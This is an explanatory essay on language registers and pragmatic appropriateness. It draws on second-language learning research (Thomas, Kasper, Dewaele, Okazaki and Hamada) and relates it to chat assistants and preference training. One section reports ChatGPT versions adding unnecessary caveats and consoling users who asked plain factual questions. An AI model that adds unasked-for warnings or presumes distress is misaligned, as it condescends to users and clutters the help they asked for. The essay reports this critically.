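# Why language models can understand a register yet misjudge when to use it

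## What is a register, and what does it mean to misjudge one?

A register is a variety of language used in a particular kind of situation, such as a legal notice, a recipe, a weather forecast or a chat between friends. Readers usually recognise a register within a line or two. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, have learned from enormous amounts of text in all these registers, and they can often explain what makes a letter formal or a text message warm. But they sometimes answer in a register that doesn't suit the situation. People learning a second language have similar trouble, and since the early 1980s linguists have distinguished between knowing the forms of a language and judging when they are appropriate.

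### Situation and features

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad describe a register by the situation in which people use it, the linguistic features common in it, and the functions that connect the two. The situation includes who takes part, what they are trying to do, whether they are speaking or writing, and whether the other person can reply. In face-to-face conversation, at least two people are together and can talk about their own lives, so they often use "I", "you" and questions. In one of the book's samples, friends on their way to a restaurant use these pronouns and questions throughout, whether they are discussing a PhD in Chicago or the lights on a tree. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular, gets no reply and has little reason to mention private feelings, so news reports contain few of these features.

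Conversation and news reports both use nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions. A guide from the University of Bamberg, which draws on earlier work by Conrad and Biber, says that analysts cannot reliably distinguish registers by the frequency of any single feature, so they have to look for features that occur together. For example, opening a tax office letter with "Hey!" does not make it friendly if it then continues in subordinate clauses.

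People start from a situation, and the linguistic features of what they say follow from it. Biber and Conrad illustrate this by imagining an unrealistic reverse case, in which someone at a computer feels an urge to produce a text with many pronouns and questions, realises that this requires a conversation, and goes to find someone to talk to. Because language follows from the situation, a speaker can go wrong in at least two ways, by misreading the situation or by reading it correctly and choosing the wrong words.

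Registers also vary in how specific they are. Academic prose is one register, the medical research article is a narrower one, and the methods section of an experimental medical article is narrower still. "Formal" and "informal" are therefore very coarse labels. Dialect differs from register because it depends on who the speakers are (their region, class or ethnic group), not on what they are doing at the moment. When chatbot users talk about "tone", they mostly mean how warm, blunt or solemn a reply sounds, which overlaps with register but is a looser idea.

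### Appropriateness

Appropriateness is how well an utterance fits its situation, as judged by people who share the norms of that situation. "Ok, see ya later" is a good way to end a conversation but a very strange way to end a textbook, and no rule of grammar explains the difference. The anthropologist Dell Hymes established appropriateness as an idea in linguistics, arguing in 1972 against Noam Chomsky's account of what it is to know a language. Chomsky's "linguistic competence" covered the ability to produce and understand grammatical sentences. Dewaele (2008) recounts in *"Appropriateness" in foreign language acquisition and use* that Hymes agreed speakers need this ability but thought the definition too narrow. Someone who could form every grammatical sentence of English but didn't know which to say to whom, when, or how would be a very odd speaker. Hymes concluded that knowing what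 to say in a given situation, and how to say it, is part of knowing the language, and he called the wider ability communicative competence.

People who share a language still disagree about what is appropriate. Dewaele discusses a test item in which a learner hears a market seller offer apples at two for 75p and has to choose the buyer's reply. The test's designers marked "Thank you. I'll buy two" as correct and "Gimme two" as wrong because they considered it rude. Dewaele doubts both verdicts, because the approved answer seems too long for a market and the seller might not mind the short one. What is appropriate also depends on who is speaking, so no list of appropriate expressions could be enough to decide it. Dewaele once spent an evening in Malaga with Spanish friends who swore freely, but when he used the same swearword, they fell silent and explained that it sounded funny coming from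 him.

The word "norm" is also ambiguous. Haugh, Kádár and Terkourafi (2021), in their *Introduction* to a handbook on the social side of language use, distinguish statistical norms, what people most often do, from moral norms, what people think one should do. The two can differ, which matters in practice for a machine that learns from text. A large collection of writing is direct evidence of what people do but patchier evidence of what they approve of, since people mostly state approval or disapproval when something has gone wrong.

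### One request, three recipients

Grammatical knowledge is knowing which sentences are well formed. Two British linguists, Geoffrey Leech and Jenny Thomas, divided much of the rest of what speakers know about language into two kinds, in work that both published in 1983. Pragmalinguistic knowledge is knowing which expressions perform which social acts, and how strong or polite each expression is. Leech described its subject matter as "the particular resources which a given language provides for conveying particular illocutions". An illocution is the act someone performs in speaking, such as a request, a promise or a warning. Sociopragmatic knowledge is knowing what is appropriate in a social situation, given the setting, the status of the people involved, how close they are, and how much one is imposing on the other. Culpeper (2015) notes in *Geoffrey Leech, 1936-2014* that Leech credited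 Thomas with formulating the distinction.

Suppose a student falls ill and needs another week to return a friend's camera, give a professor an essay, and send a court a written response to a landlord's claim.

The student might write to the friend, "Can I hang on to the camera another week? Sorry, been ill." The student might write to the professor, "Would it be possible to have an extension for my assignment? I have been ill since Monday and could hand it in next Friday." The student might write to the court, "The defendant requests an extension of seven days, to 13 March, to file a response. The defendant has been ill since 2 March and attaches a doctor's letter."

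*Researching L2 pragmatics*, a chapter on how people study second-language use, uses the question to the professor as an example of a request phrased as a question. It also describes a well-known theory of politeness by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in which three things affect how a speaker words a request: the hearer's power over the speaker, the social distance between them, and the size of the imposition. The theory predicts that the wording becomes more indirect as these increase. For example, a student would ask to borrow a book less directly from a tutor they hardly know than from a friend.

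Ren's *Second Language Pragmatics* describes the most common scheme for coding requests. It sorts them into direct requests ("Give me another week"), conventionally indirect ones ("Would it be possible…") and unconventionally indirect ones, or hints ("I've been in bed since Monday and the essay is nowhere near done"). The scheme separately counts the softening words inside a request and the reasons and apologies around it. Under this scheme, the requests to the friend and the professor are both conventionally indirect, but the one to the professor is worded more tentatively and gives a fuller reason.

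The message to the court does not fit the prediction. The court has far more power over the student than the professor does, yet "requests an extension of seven days" is the most direct wording of all the messages. "I was wondering whether you might possibly be able to give me a little longer" would be more indirect and also worse. A judge has to rule on the application, the landlord's lawyer will read it, and it stays on file, so exact dates and evidence help the student more than tentativeness. Here, purpose and medium override the usual link between power and indirectness. Even for ordinary requests, *Researching L2 pragmatics* describes the support for that link as partial. Choosing a register therefore involves more than being more polite to more important recipients.

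Here are three ways the message to the professor could go wrong. First, the student might write, "Would it be possible have extension for my assignment? I am ill since Monday." The grammar is faulty, but any professor will recognise a polite request and probably answer it as one.

Or the student writes, "You had better give me an extension until next Friday." The sentence is grammatical. The student has learned that "had better" means roughly "should" and takes it for a mild suggestion, but most English speakers hear a warning of some unstated, unpleasant consequence. The student knew that the occasion called for a polite request and tried to make one, but made a pragmalinguistic error by choosing words with the wrong force.

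Suppose a student writes to a professor who has met them once: "Hey, can I get another week on the essay? Been ill, you're a lifesaver!" The grammar is fine, and the meaning is what the student intended. A friend would find the message normal, but the professor may find it presumptuous. This error is sociopragmatic because the student has misjudged what the relationship allows. In some departments this tone is acceptable, so the message would not be an error there. A message can also be too formal. A friend who received the same request worded as if for a court would wonder whether the two of them had quarrelled.

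These examples are clear because they include the student's thoughts. Without those, "You had better give me an extension" could equally come from someone who understands its force and believes that students may threaten professors, or from someone who is angry and means it. Dewaele points out that we cannot tell from spontaneous speech whether a speaker broke a norm on purpose, and that people who judge appropriateness accurately do not always act on their judgement. Ren adopts the applied linguist Naoko Taguchi's definition of pragmatic competence, which includes knowing which forms belong in which contexts, being able to apply that knowledge flexibly as the context changes, and being free to decide whether to apply it at all. A single unsuitable message could reflect any of the three.

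### An assistant that consoles

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres. The assistant tells them to take a breath, says that plenty of people find this confusing and that there is nothing wrong with them, and then gives the answer, about 90 °C. This opening is faintly insulting because the assistant treats a request for a number as a sign of distress, though it might be kind and well judged if the user had just described failing an exam for the third time. The grammar is fine and the phrases do console, so the fault looks sociopragmatic in the terms above.

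The boiling-point exchange is invented, but it exaggerates a complaint that users have made about real products. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a March update to what was then ChatGPT's most-used model, OpenAI promised fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing", and acknowledged that problems of tone do not always show up in benchmarks. According to the technology site 9to5Mac, the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, could seem overbearing or make unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt, and the update was meant to cut back phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." The news site 9to5Google connected a similar stock phrase, which assured users that they were "not broken", with the model's answers to personal questions. Such reassurance fits a personal question better than one about boiling water, but people still found it grating. For TechRadar's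 *These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty of 'cringe'*, a journalist gave both versions the same prompts and found that awkward caveats remained in the newer one. The five prompts were picked because they tend to bring out artificial enthusiasm or clumsy empathy, so they cannot show how common the fault was. Together with OpenAI's own account, they do establish that it was real and that the update did not fully remove it.

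### How developers make an assistant

Such a habit could come from the way an assistant is made. Developers first train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict text. Given a passage from a web page, a book or a computer program, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After trillions of these steps, the result is a base model. The text it is given largely sets the register of what it writes. It tends to continue the opening of a legal notice with more legal notice, and a quarrel between teenagers with more of the quarrel. However, a base model makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with a list of further questions, as on an exam paper.

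Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this. Developers collect prompts with good replies, written by people or other models, and continue training the model on them. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the model now learns to imitate an assistant's replies. It also picks up a default register, the way it writes when the prompt doesn't specify one.

The next stage, preference optimisation, uses comparisons. For a given prompt the model produces two replies, and a person or another model marks the better one. Many developers use these verdicts to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each reply a score. A common formula relates the scores to the verdicts. If reply A scores r(A) and reply B scores r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

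1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a lead of two points gives A about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more probable, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the fine-tuned model.

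Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a similar aim but uses no separate reward model. It trains the assistant directly on pairs of replies, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the earlier model. With or without a reward model, the preference data records which reply the rater chose but not why. If a rater chooses the gentler of two replies to a grieving user, that choice doesn't specify how the model should answer a question about boiling water, so its behaviour there depends on how the training generalises.

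The consoling assistant could therefore have any of three faults. If it has a knowledge gap, it cannot tell which situations call for consolation. If it has a calibration gap, it can tell but consoles too readily. Another model with the same kind of gap might console too rarely. If it has a production gap, it selects the plain register of a factual answer but cannot write it convincingly, and still includes consoling phrases.

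## Why do language learners misuse expressions they know?

Jenny Thomas separated the two kinds of knowledge to explain errors. In *Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Failure* (1983), she defined pragmatic failure as "the inability to understand what is meant by what is said", which she meant to cover fluent speakers who give the wrong impression as well as confused listeners. One of her examples is the Russian word *konechno*, which dictionaries translate as "of course" but Russians use as a warm yes. If a Russian visitor answers the question "Is it a good restaurant?" with "Of course", he means to recommend it, but an English listener may think he is calling the question stupid.

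Misjudging how strong an expression sounds is a pragmalinguistic failure, and Thomas thought teachers could correct it almost as they correct grammar. An expression's strength is a convention of the language, so a teacher can state it without discussing how people ought to behave. She thought sociopragmatic failure was much harder to correct because it comes from beliefs, such as how much one may ask of a stranger. Students who readily accept corrections to their English may resent corrections to their social judgement, and Thomas thought they had good reason to. Wyner, in *Second Language Pragmatic Competence*, identifies lack of awareness as a further difficulty, since learners have to see how their choices affect other people before they can change them.

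Thomas argues that speakers make errors because they don't know something or believe something false. This explains many of the errors researchers have since recorded, but not all.

### Gaps in what learners know

Some learners know the grammar of an expression but not what it is for. Satomi Takahashi found that advanced Japanese learners of English chose "Would you please…" over "I was wondering if you could…" and "Would it be possible for you to…". They had evidently learned the longer constructions, but Takahashi concluded that they didn't know English speakers can soften a request by making its syntax more complex.

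Kasper, in *Four perspectives on L2 pragmatic development*, compares this with a learner who had a different problem. The researcher Mary Ann Robinson asked Japanese learners to refuse a friend who wanted help moving house, and to think aloud while composing their answers. One of them tried "I would like", stopped, remarked that with friends "would like is too polite", and settled on "I want to study". She knew the form and knew that it was more polite than "I want", but she was mistaken about how Americans talk to their friends. Without a record of her thinking, a teacher would probably have concluded that she needed a lesson on "would like".

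Learners often get their beliefs about what is appropriate to say from their first language. Kasper cites learners who thanked people in English with translated blessings such as "May God increase your bounty". Good grammar can make this worse, because it lets learners express more of what they would say in their first language. Tomoko Takahashi and Leslie Beebe wrote that advanced learners have "the rope to hang themselves". Lessons can also mislead learners. According to Wyner, learners of Japanese in one study rejected compliments more than Japanese speakers do, apparently because their textbooks had stressed modesty.

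Other learners communicate well despite weak grammar. Wes, a learner whom Richard Schmidt followed for three years, hardly improved his grammar but became a much more effective communicator. Children in another study made polite requests in ungrammatical sentences such as "We can go in front of you?" Knowing how to form sentences and knowing how to use them can evidently develop separately.

### Which errors learners mind

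Kathleen Bardovi-Harlig and Zoltán Dörnyei compared the two kinds of knowledge on a larger scale in 1998. By Wyner's account, they tested 173 learners of English in the United States, 370 in Hungary, and 165 teachers, most of them Italian. Participants watched a video of short scenes with apologies, refusals, requests and suggestions. Some scenes contained a grammatical error, some contained a line that was grammatical but unsuitable, and some had no fault. Participants said whether each scene had a problem and rated how bad it was.

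Learners in Hungary and their teachers considered the grammatical errors more serious than the unsuitable lines, while learners in the United States and their teachers thought the opposite. More proficient students in Hungary rated both kinds of error as more serious than less proficient students did, but the difference was much greater for grammar.

Learners can develop a sense of what is appropriate without living among speakers of the language. When Niezgoda and Röver repeated the study with Czech students, a select group on a competitive teacher-training course, the students noticed far more errors of both kinds than the comparison group in the United States and judged both kinds more severely. The general pattern still favours learners who live where the language is spoken, and Wyner counts another replication, Schauer's (2006) *Pragmatic awareness in ESL and EFL contexts*, among the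 studies that support it.

The severity ratings are also hard to interpret. A student in Hungary who gives an unsuitable request a low rating may see nothing wrong with it, or may notice the problem but think it trivial compared with a wrong tense. Wyner suggests that language exams encourage the second attitude, since they often test form more than communication.

The answer key is also questionable. In one scene, a student called Anna knocks on her teacher's door, greets the teacher, gives her name and says, "If you don't mind, I would like you to fill this in for me." The key marks this as inappropriate, presumably because a student should ask a teacher rather than tell her. *L2 pragmatics as ‘intercultural pragmatics’* (2019) objects that Anna is plainly trying to be polite, and that the test treats appropriateness as more clear-cut than it is. A learner who saw no problem with Anna's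 request may have given her credit for trying to be polite.

### Fluent but rude

Another way to study learners is to have them choose between people, since an error matters more in some decisions than in others. Cook (2001), in *Why can't learners of JFL distinguish polite from impolite speech styles?* (JFL is Japanese as a foreign language), starts from the idea that many linguistic forms point to a social context, as smoke points to fire. In Japanese, much of that context is signaled by verb endings, which can be polite or plain. Speakers can also add particles such as *yo*, which sounds pushy in the wrong place.

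Cook asked 120 beginning and intermediate students at a university in Hawaii to listen to three non-native speakers introduce themselves in Japanese for a job in a clothes shop, then pick the best candidate. The most popular choice was a fluent applicant with the best skills and working hours. But this applicant used plain endings and the particle *yo* a great deal, and every native-speaking teacher thought this impolite enough to rule the applicant out.

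The title of Cook's study suggests that the students couldn't hear the difference. But Okazaki and Hamada (2023) point out in *Recognition of Politeness in Speech Style by Japanese Learners* that she ran the exercise as part of a course test, and that the results don't show whether students missed the rudeness or heard it and cared more about fluency. They therefore ran a similar exercise with 16 exchange students, most of whom had been in Japan for a month or less, and 15 native speakers who were not language teachers. In it, three applicants sought a job in a restaurant whose manager wanted polite Japanese, work experience in Japan, free evenings all week and some ability to cook. Applicant A spoke fluently and met every condition except politeness. For example, she said "I'm very good at Japanese" and ended the sentence with *yo*. Applicant C was hesitant, inexperienced and couldn't cook,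 but spoke very politely.

Thirteen of the 16 learners chose A, but so did nine of the 15 native speakers, so choosing her was not in itself a mistake. The two groups differed in the reasons they wrote down. Eleven native speakers criticised A's manners and none praised them, whereas four learners described her as polite. Three learners called C impolite, which no native speaker did.

Between two and four months later, the same learners read similar interviews and underlined anything they found very polite or rude. All 16 marked polite expressions that the researchers had given to C. Nine now criticised A's manners, up from five, but 11 still chose her. Okazaki and Hamada conclude that learners know the polite forms but give them less weight than native speakers do. The choices alone are weak evidence, since 11 out of 16 is not far from nine out of 15, and two learners still thought A polite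 after reading her words. The comments are better evidence, because most of these learners could recognise a polite expression, yet many didn't treat its absence as a serious fault in a waitress.

### Saying too much

Learners can also choose suitable expressions but use too many of them. In *Too Many Words*, Blum-Kulka and Olshtain (1986) compared requests by native and non-native speakers in a project covering seven languages and dialects. They found that the two groups differed systematically in how many words they used, and proposed several ways the extra length might cause pragmatic failure.

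Suppose the student who needs an extension writes to the professor: "Would it be possible to have an extension? I have been ill since Monday. I had a fever and could not sit at my desk, and my flatmate can confirm this. I know you are very busy and I am sorry to trouble you. I always hand in my work on time." None of these sentences is rude, but together they make the illness sound invented. A learner might write this way because she doesn't know that the first two sentences are enough, or because she suspects they are but adds the rest to be safe.

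Listeners disagree about how much detail is too much. Shleykina (2021), in *Pragmatic failure revisited*, recorded how 85 Russian students replied when an examiner greeted them with "How are you?" before an oral exam in English. Some replied at length and mentioned problems with their classes or "tons of homework". Three of the five native-speaking judges found this entirely appropriate, but the other two did not, and one of them heard it as complaining to the examiner.

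Shleykina was repeating a 1994 study by Adam Jaworski, in which judges rated 45.8% of the replies from 72 advanced Polish learners as worse than "somewhat OK". She expected the Russians to do badly too, because Russians mostly ask the equivalent question among friends and an examiner would rarely ask it. Only 8.2% of their replies fell below that mark. The two studies had different judges, and only Shleykina trained hers, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, learners evidently don't always make errors where their own language differs from the one they are learning, even when the difference makes errors likely.

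### Knowledge and control

Seven of the Russian students' replies to "How are you?" received bad ratings. Three students said nothing, and one said, "I'd rather not say." Of the other three, one gave her name, one said "That's right" and one said "So". The student who gave her name surely didn't think that was how to answer the question in English. Shleykina attributes the last three replies to confusion, perhaps from exam nerves, and calls them "blurts", Thomas's word for slips by people who normally know better.

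To explain this sort of difficulty, the psychologist Ellen Bialystok distinguished how well learners have organised their knowledge of a language from how well they control their attention when selecting from it. She argued that adults already know from their first language what requests, hints and degrees of politeness are, so their main task is to gain control. They need to find the right expression while also following the conversation, remembering the vocabulary and getting the grammar right.

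Kasper describes conversations that fit this account. In a role play by Tim Hassall, a learner of Indonesian asked for a cinema ticket with *saya mau*, "I want", and then asked the price. When he heard it, he used *saya mau* again to say he wanted one ticket. An Indonesian would just have said "One", with a polite term of address. The learner could certainly have produced a single word, but he seems to have had no attention left for fitting his request to what the clerk had just said. Juliane House saw similarly ill-fitting replies from advanced German learners of English.

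But Kasper notes that nobody had tested Bialystok's model directly, and that these observations all came from classroom learners doing role plays. Even fluent speakers find role plays demanding because they have to invent the situation as they talk, so the task may have caused some of the awkwardness.

If poor control were the main cause of learners' errors, most of the errors should disappear when learners have time to think, but many remain. Robinson's learner went back and forth between "would like" and "want" before choosing the worse one. Satomi Takahashi's learners didn't know a fact about English, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adults already have most of the knowledge they need. Blum-Kulka and Olshtain's participants wrote their requests on questionnaires, so the pressure of conversation can't explain the extra words.

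Okazaki and Hamada's findings give the model some support. More learners criticised applicant A's manners when they could read her words, as one would expect if listening had taken up most of their attention. But they had also spent several more months in Japan by then, which may also explain the change, and most of them still chose her. So something like Bialystok's distinction is needed to explain blurts and the repeated request at the cinema, but control accounts for only some of the learners' mistakes.

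### Knowing better

People also misuse expressions when they have time to think and know the norm. Dewaele suggests that conflicting norms from their other languages may be part of the reason, citing comments from a web questionnaire completed by 1,579 multilinguals. One respondent, Lameen, wrote that speaking Japanese "makes me exaggerate my politeness to a ridiculous extent". Francine, an English speaker, rejected French norms for how women should talk but noticed that she followed them whenever she spoke French. The questionnaire wasn't designed to study appropriateness, and Dewaele offers these comments only as illustrations, but they show that people can know they are overdoing something and still do it.

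The mistakes of returning exchange students are harder to explain. These students come home with a wider range of French or German, including slang, and Dewaele reports that they may use informal forms in formal speech. Many of their teachers complain that they still can't tell where each form belongs, which would mean they lack knowledge. Or they may know where it belongs, but think of the informal word first after months of talking mainly to friends.

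Caution can instead make learners avoid expressions they know. When researchers gave Japanese speakers with advanced English five situations likely to make someone angry, those who had learned English mainly in classrooms avoided angry words. Learners know that misusing such words could have serious consequences.

### Departing from a norm on purpose

As a schoolboy, Dewaele went on a trip to Paris with a class of Flemish pupils. They sat on the lawn in front of the Invalides, despite a sign forbidding it. When an elderly guard shouted at them, one of Dewaele's friends answered "Avec ta sale gueule", roughly "Shut your gob". The guard, a war veteran, was outraged. Dewaele's father, who was their teacher, calmed him by explaining that the boy was Flemish and that the words meant no more to him than "mussels and chips". This explanation was convenient, but the teacher had taught the class such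 expressions himself, and Dewaele thinks his friend may well have used this one deliberately.

Researchers can mistake a learner's choice for ignorance. Shoichi Matsumura studied how Japanese students gave advice in English to people of higher, equal and lower status. After a stay in Canada, the students went home and began to depart from English norms again. From their answers alone, they seemed to have forgotten what they had learned. But in group interviews, two of them explained that they still knew what Canadians would do and preferred not to advise people of higher status. One thought it wrong for a student to advise someone older, and the other would rather stay silent than express opinions in front of such a person.

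Such resistance is common. *Negotiating politeness practices in L2 Japanese* (McConachy and Fujino, 2021) cites work by Noriko Ishihara and Elaine Tarone, among others, on learners who resist Japanese politeness practices, including gendered ways of speaking. Anne Barron followed 33 Irish learners of German through ten months in Germany. Wyner reports that many of them considered their way of speaking part of their personality and saw no reason to change it. Korean shopkeepers in Los Angeles knew that their African American customers wanted friendlier conversation, but they considered such chat ill-bred and kept to business.

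Ignorance and preference can also occur in the same person. Kasper describes Kyle, an American learner of Indonesian who called everyone *anda* ("you"), apparently without realising that this is rude to people of higher status. He had noticed that Indonesians use many terms of address, but he wanted above all to feel comfortable, which for him meant playing down differences in rank. He might therefore not have followed the rule even if he had known it.

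Together, these studies separate at least six causes of an unsuitable utterance:

- The speaker doesn't know how strong or polite an expression is, like the Russian who says "Of course". If he has read the situation correctly, this is a production gap.
- The speaker has a wrong belief about what the situation calls for, perhaps from a first language or a textbook. This is a knowledge gap.
- The speaker recognises that a form is unsuitable but gives this too little weight beside fluency, grammar or some other merit. This is a calibration gap.
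- The speaker uses a form too readily out of habit, or too rarely out of caution. This is also a calibration gap.
- The speaker knows what to say but can't find it in time, which is a production gap of a temporary kind.
- The speaker knows the norm and departs from it on purpose. This is not a gap at all, and Matsumura discovered it only by asking.

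## How do learners come to judge what is appropriate?

Learners can find out what suits a situation from living among speakers of the language, from a teacher's explanations, from practice, and from how people correct or react to them. Each works well for some things and hardly at all for others. What learners pick up seems to depend largely on what other people are willing to comment on.

### Living among speakers

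According to Wyner and Cohen (2015), in *Second language pragmatic ability*, living among speakers gives learners more to learn from if they want to mix with local people and those meetings go well.

Comparisons between learners at home and abroad can also be hard to interpret. In 1987 Tomoko Takahashi and Leslie Beebe had Japanese learners of English complete written dialogues by refusing requests, invitations, offers and suggestions. Learners in Japan carried over more Japanese habits than learners in an English-speaking country, although the group in Japan knew more English on average. One explanation is that the learners in Japan had met too little real English and fell back on Japanese. But the learners abroad also sounded more American because their refusals were more direct, and they may have been direct only because they didn't know the longer, less direct expressions.

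Following the same learners over time gives better evidence of what exposure teaches. Rod Ellis followed two children who were beginners in English. Matsuda (1999), in *Interlanguage Pragmatics*, reports that they made considerable progress with requests and learned set phrases by rote, but took much longer to learn which request suited which person. Salsbury and Bardovi-Harlig followed adult beginners for a year and found that they acquired softening words in a fairly fixed order: "maybe", "think", "can", "will", "would", "could". Kasper recounts that learners who had "would" and "could" in their grammar didn't necessarily use them to soften a disagreement. Even the more advanced learners relied heavily on words like "maybe", whose meaning is obvious.

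From studies like these, Matsuda describes learning in three stages. Learners first recognise which act a situation calls for, then manage to perform it (perhaps giving offence without meaning to), and only later choose wording that suits the situation. Matsuda had few long-term studies to draw on, and hardly any of complete beginners. Still, the three stages fit the cases above, and they suggest that time abroad helps least with the last one.

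### Does a learner have to notice?

Richard Schmidt, the linguist who followed Wes, proposed the noticing hypothesis, which holds that learners can only learn from something in the language around them if they consciously register it. He distinguished noticing from understanding. A learner who hears someone begin a request with "I'm terribly sorry to bother you", and is aware of having heard it, has noticed the phrase. Understanding means connecting the phrase with the circumstances, such as how well the two people know each other, which of them has more power and how large the favour is. A learner who only notices the phrase might use it even when asking someone to pass the salt.

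Some of the evidence comes from Margaret DuFon's study of six learners of Indonesian who lived with host families. In their journals, all six wrote a good deal about greetings and the many Indonesian words for "you". One of them was Kyle, the learner who called everyone *anda*. Another, Charlene, was anxious to show respect. She noticed the same variety of terms, but worked out who used which to whom and then followed the rules herself. Kasper concludes that noticing is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of learning.

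The study supports "not sufficient" better than it supports "necessary". Indonesians often ask people whether they have ever done something, such as visiting Bali. The normal negative answer is *belum*, "not yet". *Tidak*, "no", is possible, but it implies that the visit will never happen and that the question was based on a mistake. To choose correctly, learners have to know what Indonesians expect people to do sooner or later. None of the six learners wrote about these questions in their journals, yet within about two months all six progressed from silence or an English "no", through wrong uses of *tidak*, to *belum*.

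A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the learners noticed *belum* in conversation and didn't think it worth writing down. That is quite likely, because their hosts kept drawing attention to it by repeating the answer correctly, translating it or asking whether the learner really meant "no". But the hypothesis is difficult to test, because if a journal entry counts as evidence of noticing and a missing entry doesn't count against it, journals can never show that someone learned without noticing. Kasper acknowledges that studies of second-language pragmatics had not tested the hypothesis explicitly.

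The hosts in DuFon's study were helpful about *tidak*, apparently because they took it for a grammatical mistake, and people feel free to correct a foreigner's grammar. But nobody seems to have told Kyle that *anda* was rude.

### What students learned from their advisers

In *Learning the Rules of Academic Talk*, Bardovi-Harlig and Hartford (1993) studied a setting where learners get quick feedback on some of their choices and almost none on others. The setting was the meeting where a graduate student at an American university and a faculty member agree on the student's courses. The researchers taped these meetings over a semester with advanced non-native speakers of English and compared them with similar data from native speakers.

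The researchers analysed how students suggested courses and rejected ones that the adviser had proposed. They looked at how often students did each, how they worded it and whether it succeeded.

Over the semester, the non-native students got better at choosing what to do in the meeting. They made more suggestions and fewer rejections, as native speakers do, and became more successful at getting what they wanted. Their wording changed less, and by the end they still sounded blunter than their native-speaking classmates. They still used fewer mitigators, which are softening devices such as "I was thinking" or "maybe" in "I was thinking maybe I could take syntax." They also used aggravators, which make an utterance more forceful ("I've decided to take syntax"), while the native speakers did not.

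Kasper reproduces an exchange from the researchers' earlier recordings that illustrates what a student has to learn. An adviser tells a student to take a course on American culture. The student asks which course that is, whether it is required and what time it meets, and says that so many credits would be crazy. More than 20 turns later, the student is still asking who teaches it and whether there is a paper to write. The adviser answers each question helpfully and says the course shouldn't be terribly difficult. Proposing a different course would probably have been quicker than asking questions. Kasper interprets the exchange as showing that the student knows a question can express reluctance but doesn't know when this will work.

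Bardovi-Harlig and Hartford attribute the uneven progress to the feedback students receive. When a student turns down a course without suggesting another, the adviser has to keep trying, and the student can tell that the meeting is going badly. But when a student bluntly proposes a suitable course, the adviser can simply approve it, even if the student seemed rather rude. The approval gives the student no information about the wording, much as a rater's preference between two chatbot replies doesn't show the reason for it.

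The same researchers later analysed 94 advising sessions to see what students could have learned from them. Matsuda reports that advisers taught students, openly or by implication, that they should make suggestions, which courses they could reasonably suggest, and that a counter-suggestion was better than a refusal. But advisers said almost nothing about how to phrase a suggestion. Students also had no one to copy, because the meetings are private, so they never hear how a native-speaking classmate talks to an adviser, and they might seem presumptuous if they talked like the adviser.

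This explanation is persuasive but untested, because the study had no comparison group of students whose advisers commented on their wording. Difficult grammar could also account for some of the missing mitigators. In a study of Finnish learners of English, Kärkkäinen found that the weaker ones softened their statements mainly with "I think" and "I know", while the stronger ones used more modal verbs and adverbs, though still fewer than native speakers. But grammar doesn't explain why the students added aggravators. In DuFon's study, a rough comparison, hosts did respond to the form of learners' answers, and all the learners acquired *belum*, although learning a single word is a much smaller task than learning to soften a suggestion.

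These students improved more in their choice of act, which is a social judgement, than in how strongly they worded it. This seems to conflict with Thomas's view that the strength of expressions is easier to correct than social judgement. But Thomas was writing about what a teacher can correct, and nobody was correcting the students' wording in the advising sessions.

### What teaching adds

In explicit teaching, a teacher explains or discusses how people use an expression. In implicit teaching, students meet the expression in suitable contexts and practise it without being told the rule. Implicit teaching involves more than exposure, since someone has chosen the examples and arranged the practice.

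Researchers usually report the effect of teaching as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. *Meta-analysis as an emerging trend to scrutinize the effectiveness of L2 pragmatics* (2022) summarises the studies that have pooled such results. The earliest, Jeon and Kaya (2006), combined 13 studies and found an effect of 0.70 for explicit teaching and 0.44 for implicit teaching, compared with untaught control groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student would do better than about 76% of untaught students after explicit teaching and about 67% after implicit teaching. Plonsky and Zhuang (2019) pooled 50 studies and found a much larger overall effect of 1.52. Explicit teaching again had the larger effect, and effects were also larger when lessons went on for longer and when studies used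 role play.

Part of the variation comes from how researchers measure improvement. When Jeon and Kaya compared students' scores before and after the lessons, instead of comparing taught with untaught students, the effects rose to 1.9 for explicit and 1.01 for implicit teaching. Boers, Bryfonski and colleagues (2021), in *A call for cautious interpretation of meta-analytic reviews*, explain that scores from the same people vary less than scores from different people, so the standard deviation is smaller and *d* is larger. Researchers in the field therefore call an effect large if it is at least about 1.00 when they compare two groups, but at least about 1.40 when they compare one group with itself.

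Boers and colleagues tested how much this matters by re-analysing another 2019 meta-analysis, by Yousefi and Nassaji, which had mixed between-group and within-group designs. The original overall effect was 1.10, with 1.21 for explicit and 0.85 for implicit teaching. After separating the designs and dropping four studies, Boers and colleagues found effects of 1.11 between groups and 1.32 within groups, so teaching does seem to work. Yousefi and Nassaji had also reported that teaching by computer was more effective than teaching face to face, but the re-analysis found the opposite between groups, with effects of 1.27 face to face and 0.65 by computer. Boers and colleagues concentrated on that comparison and left aside the one between explicit and implicit teaching. That comparison could have similar problems, although several meta-analyses have found explicit teaching more effective. A later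 meta-analysis, of 17 Iranian studies on teaching requests, found effects of 1.53 for explicit and 1.20 for implicit teaching, on a scale much like *d*.

The choice of test also affects the result. Yousefi and Nassaji found larger effects on understanding than on production, and larger effects when students picked an answer from a list, though this pattern differed between explicit and implicit teaching. In Iran, where much of this research takes place, a review of 54 studies found that the most common test was multiple choice, with students reading a situation and choosing what to say. A student can pass such a test by remembering the rule from the lesson, without having to find the words in conversation. *A methodological synthesis of research on the effects of instruction in L2* (2026), which examined 99 studies published since 2010, identifies a general bias towards tests of explicit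 knowledge, along with small samples, non-random groups and missing control groups. Such tests probably exaggerate the benefits of explicit teaching, and they reveal little about what students can do when talking.

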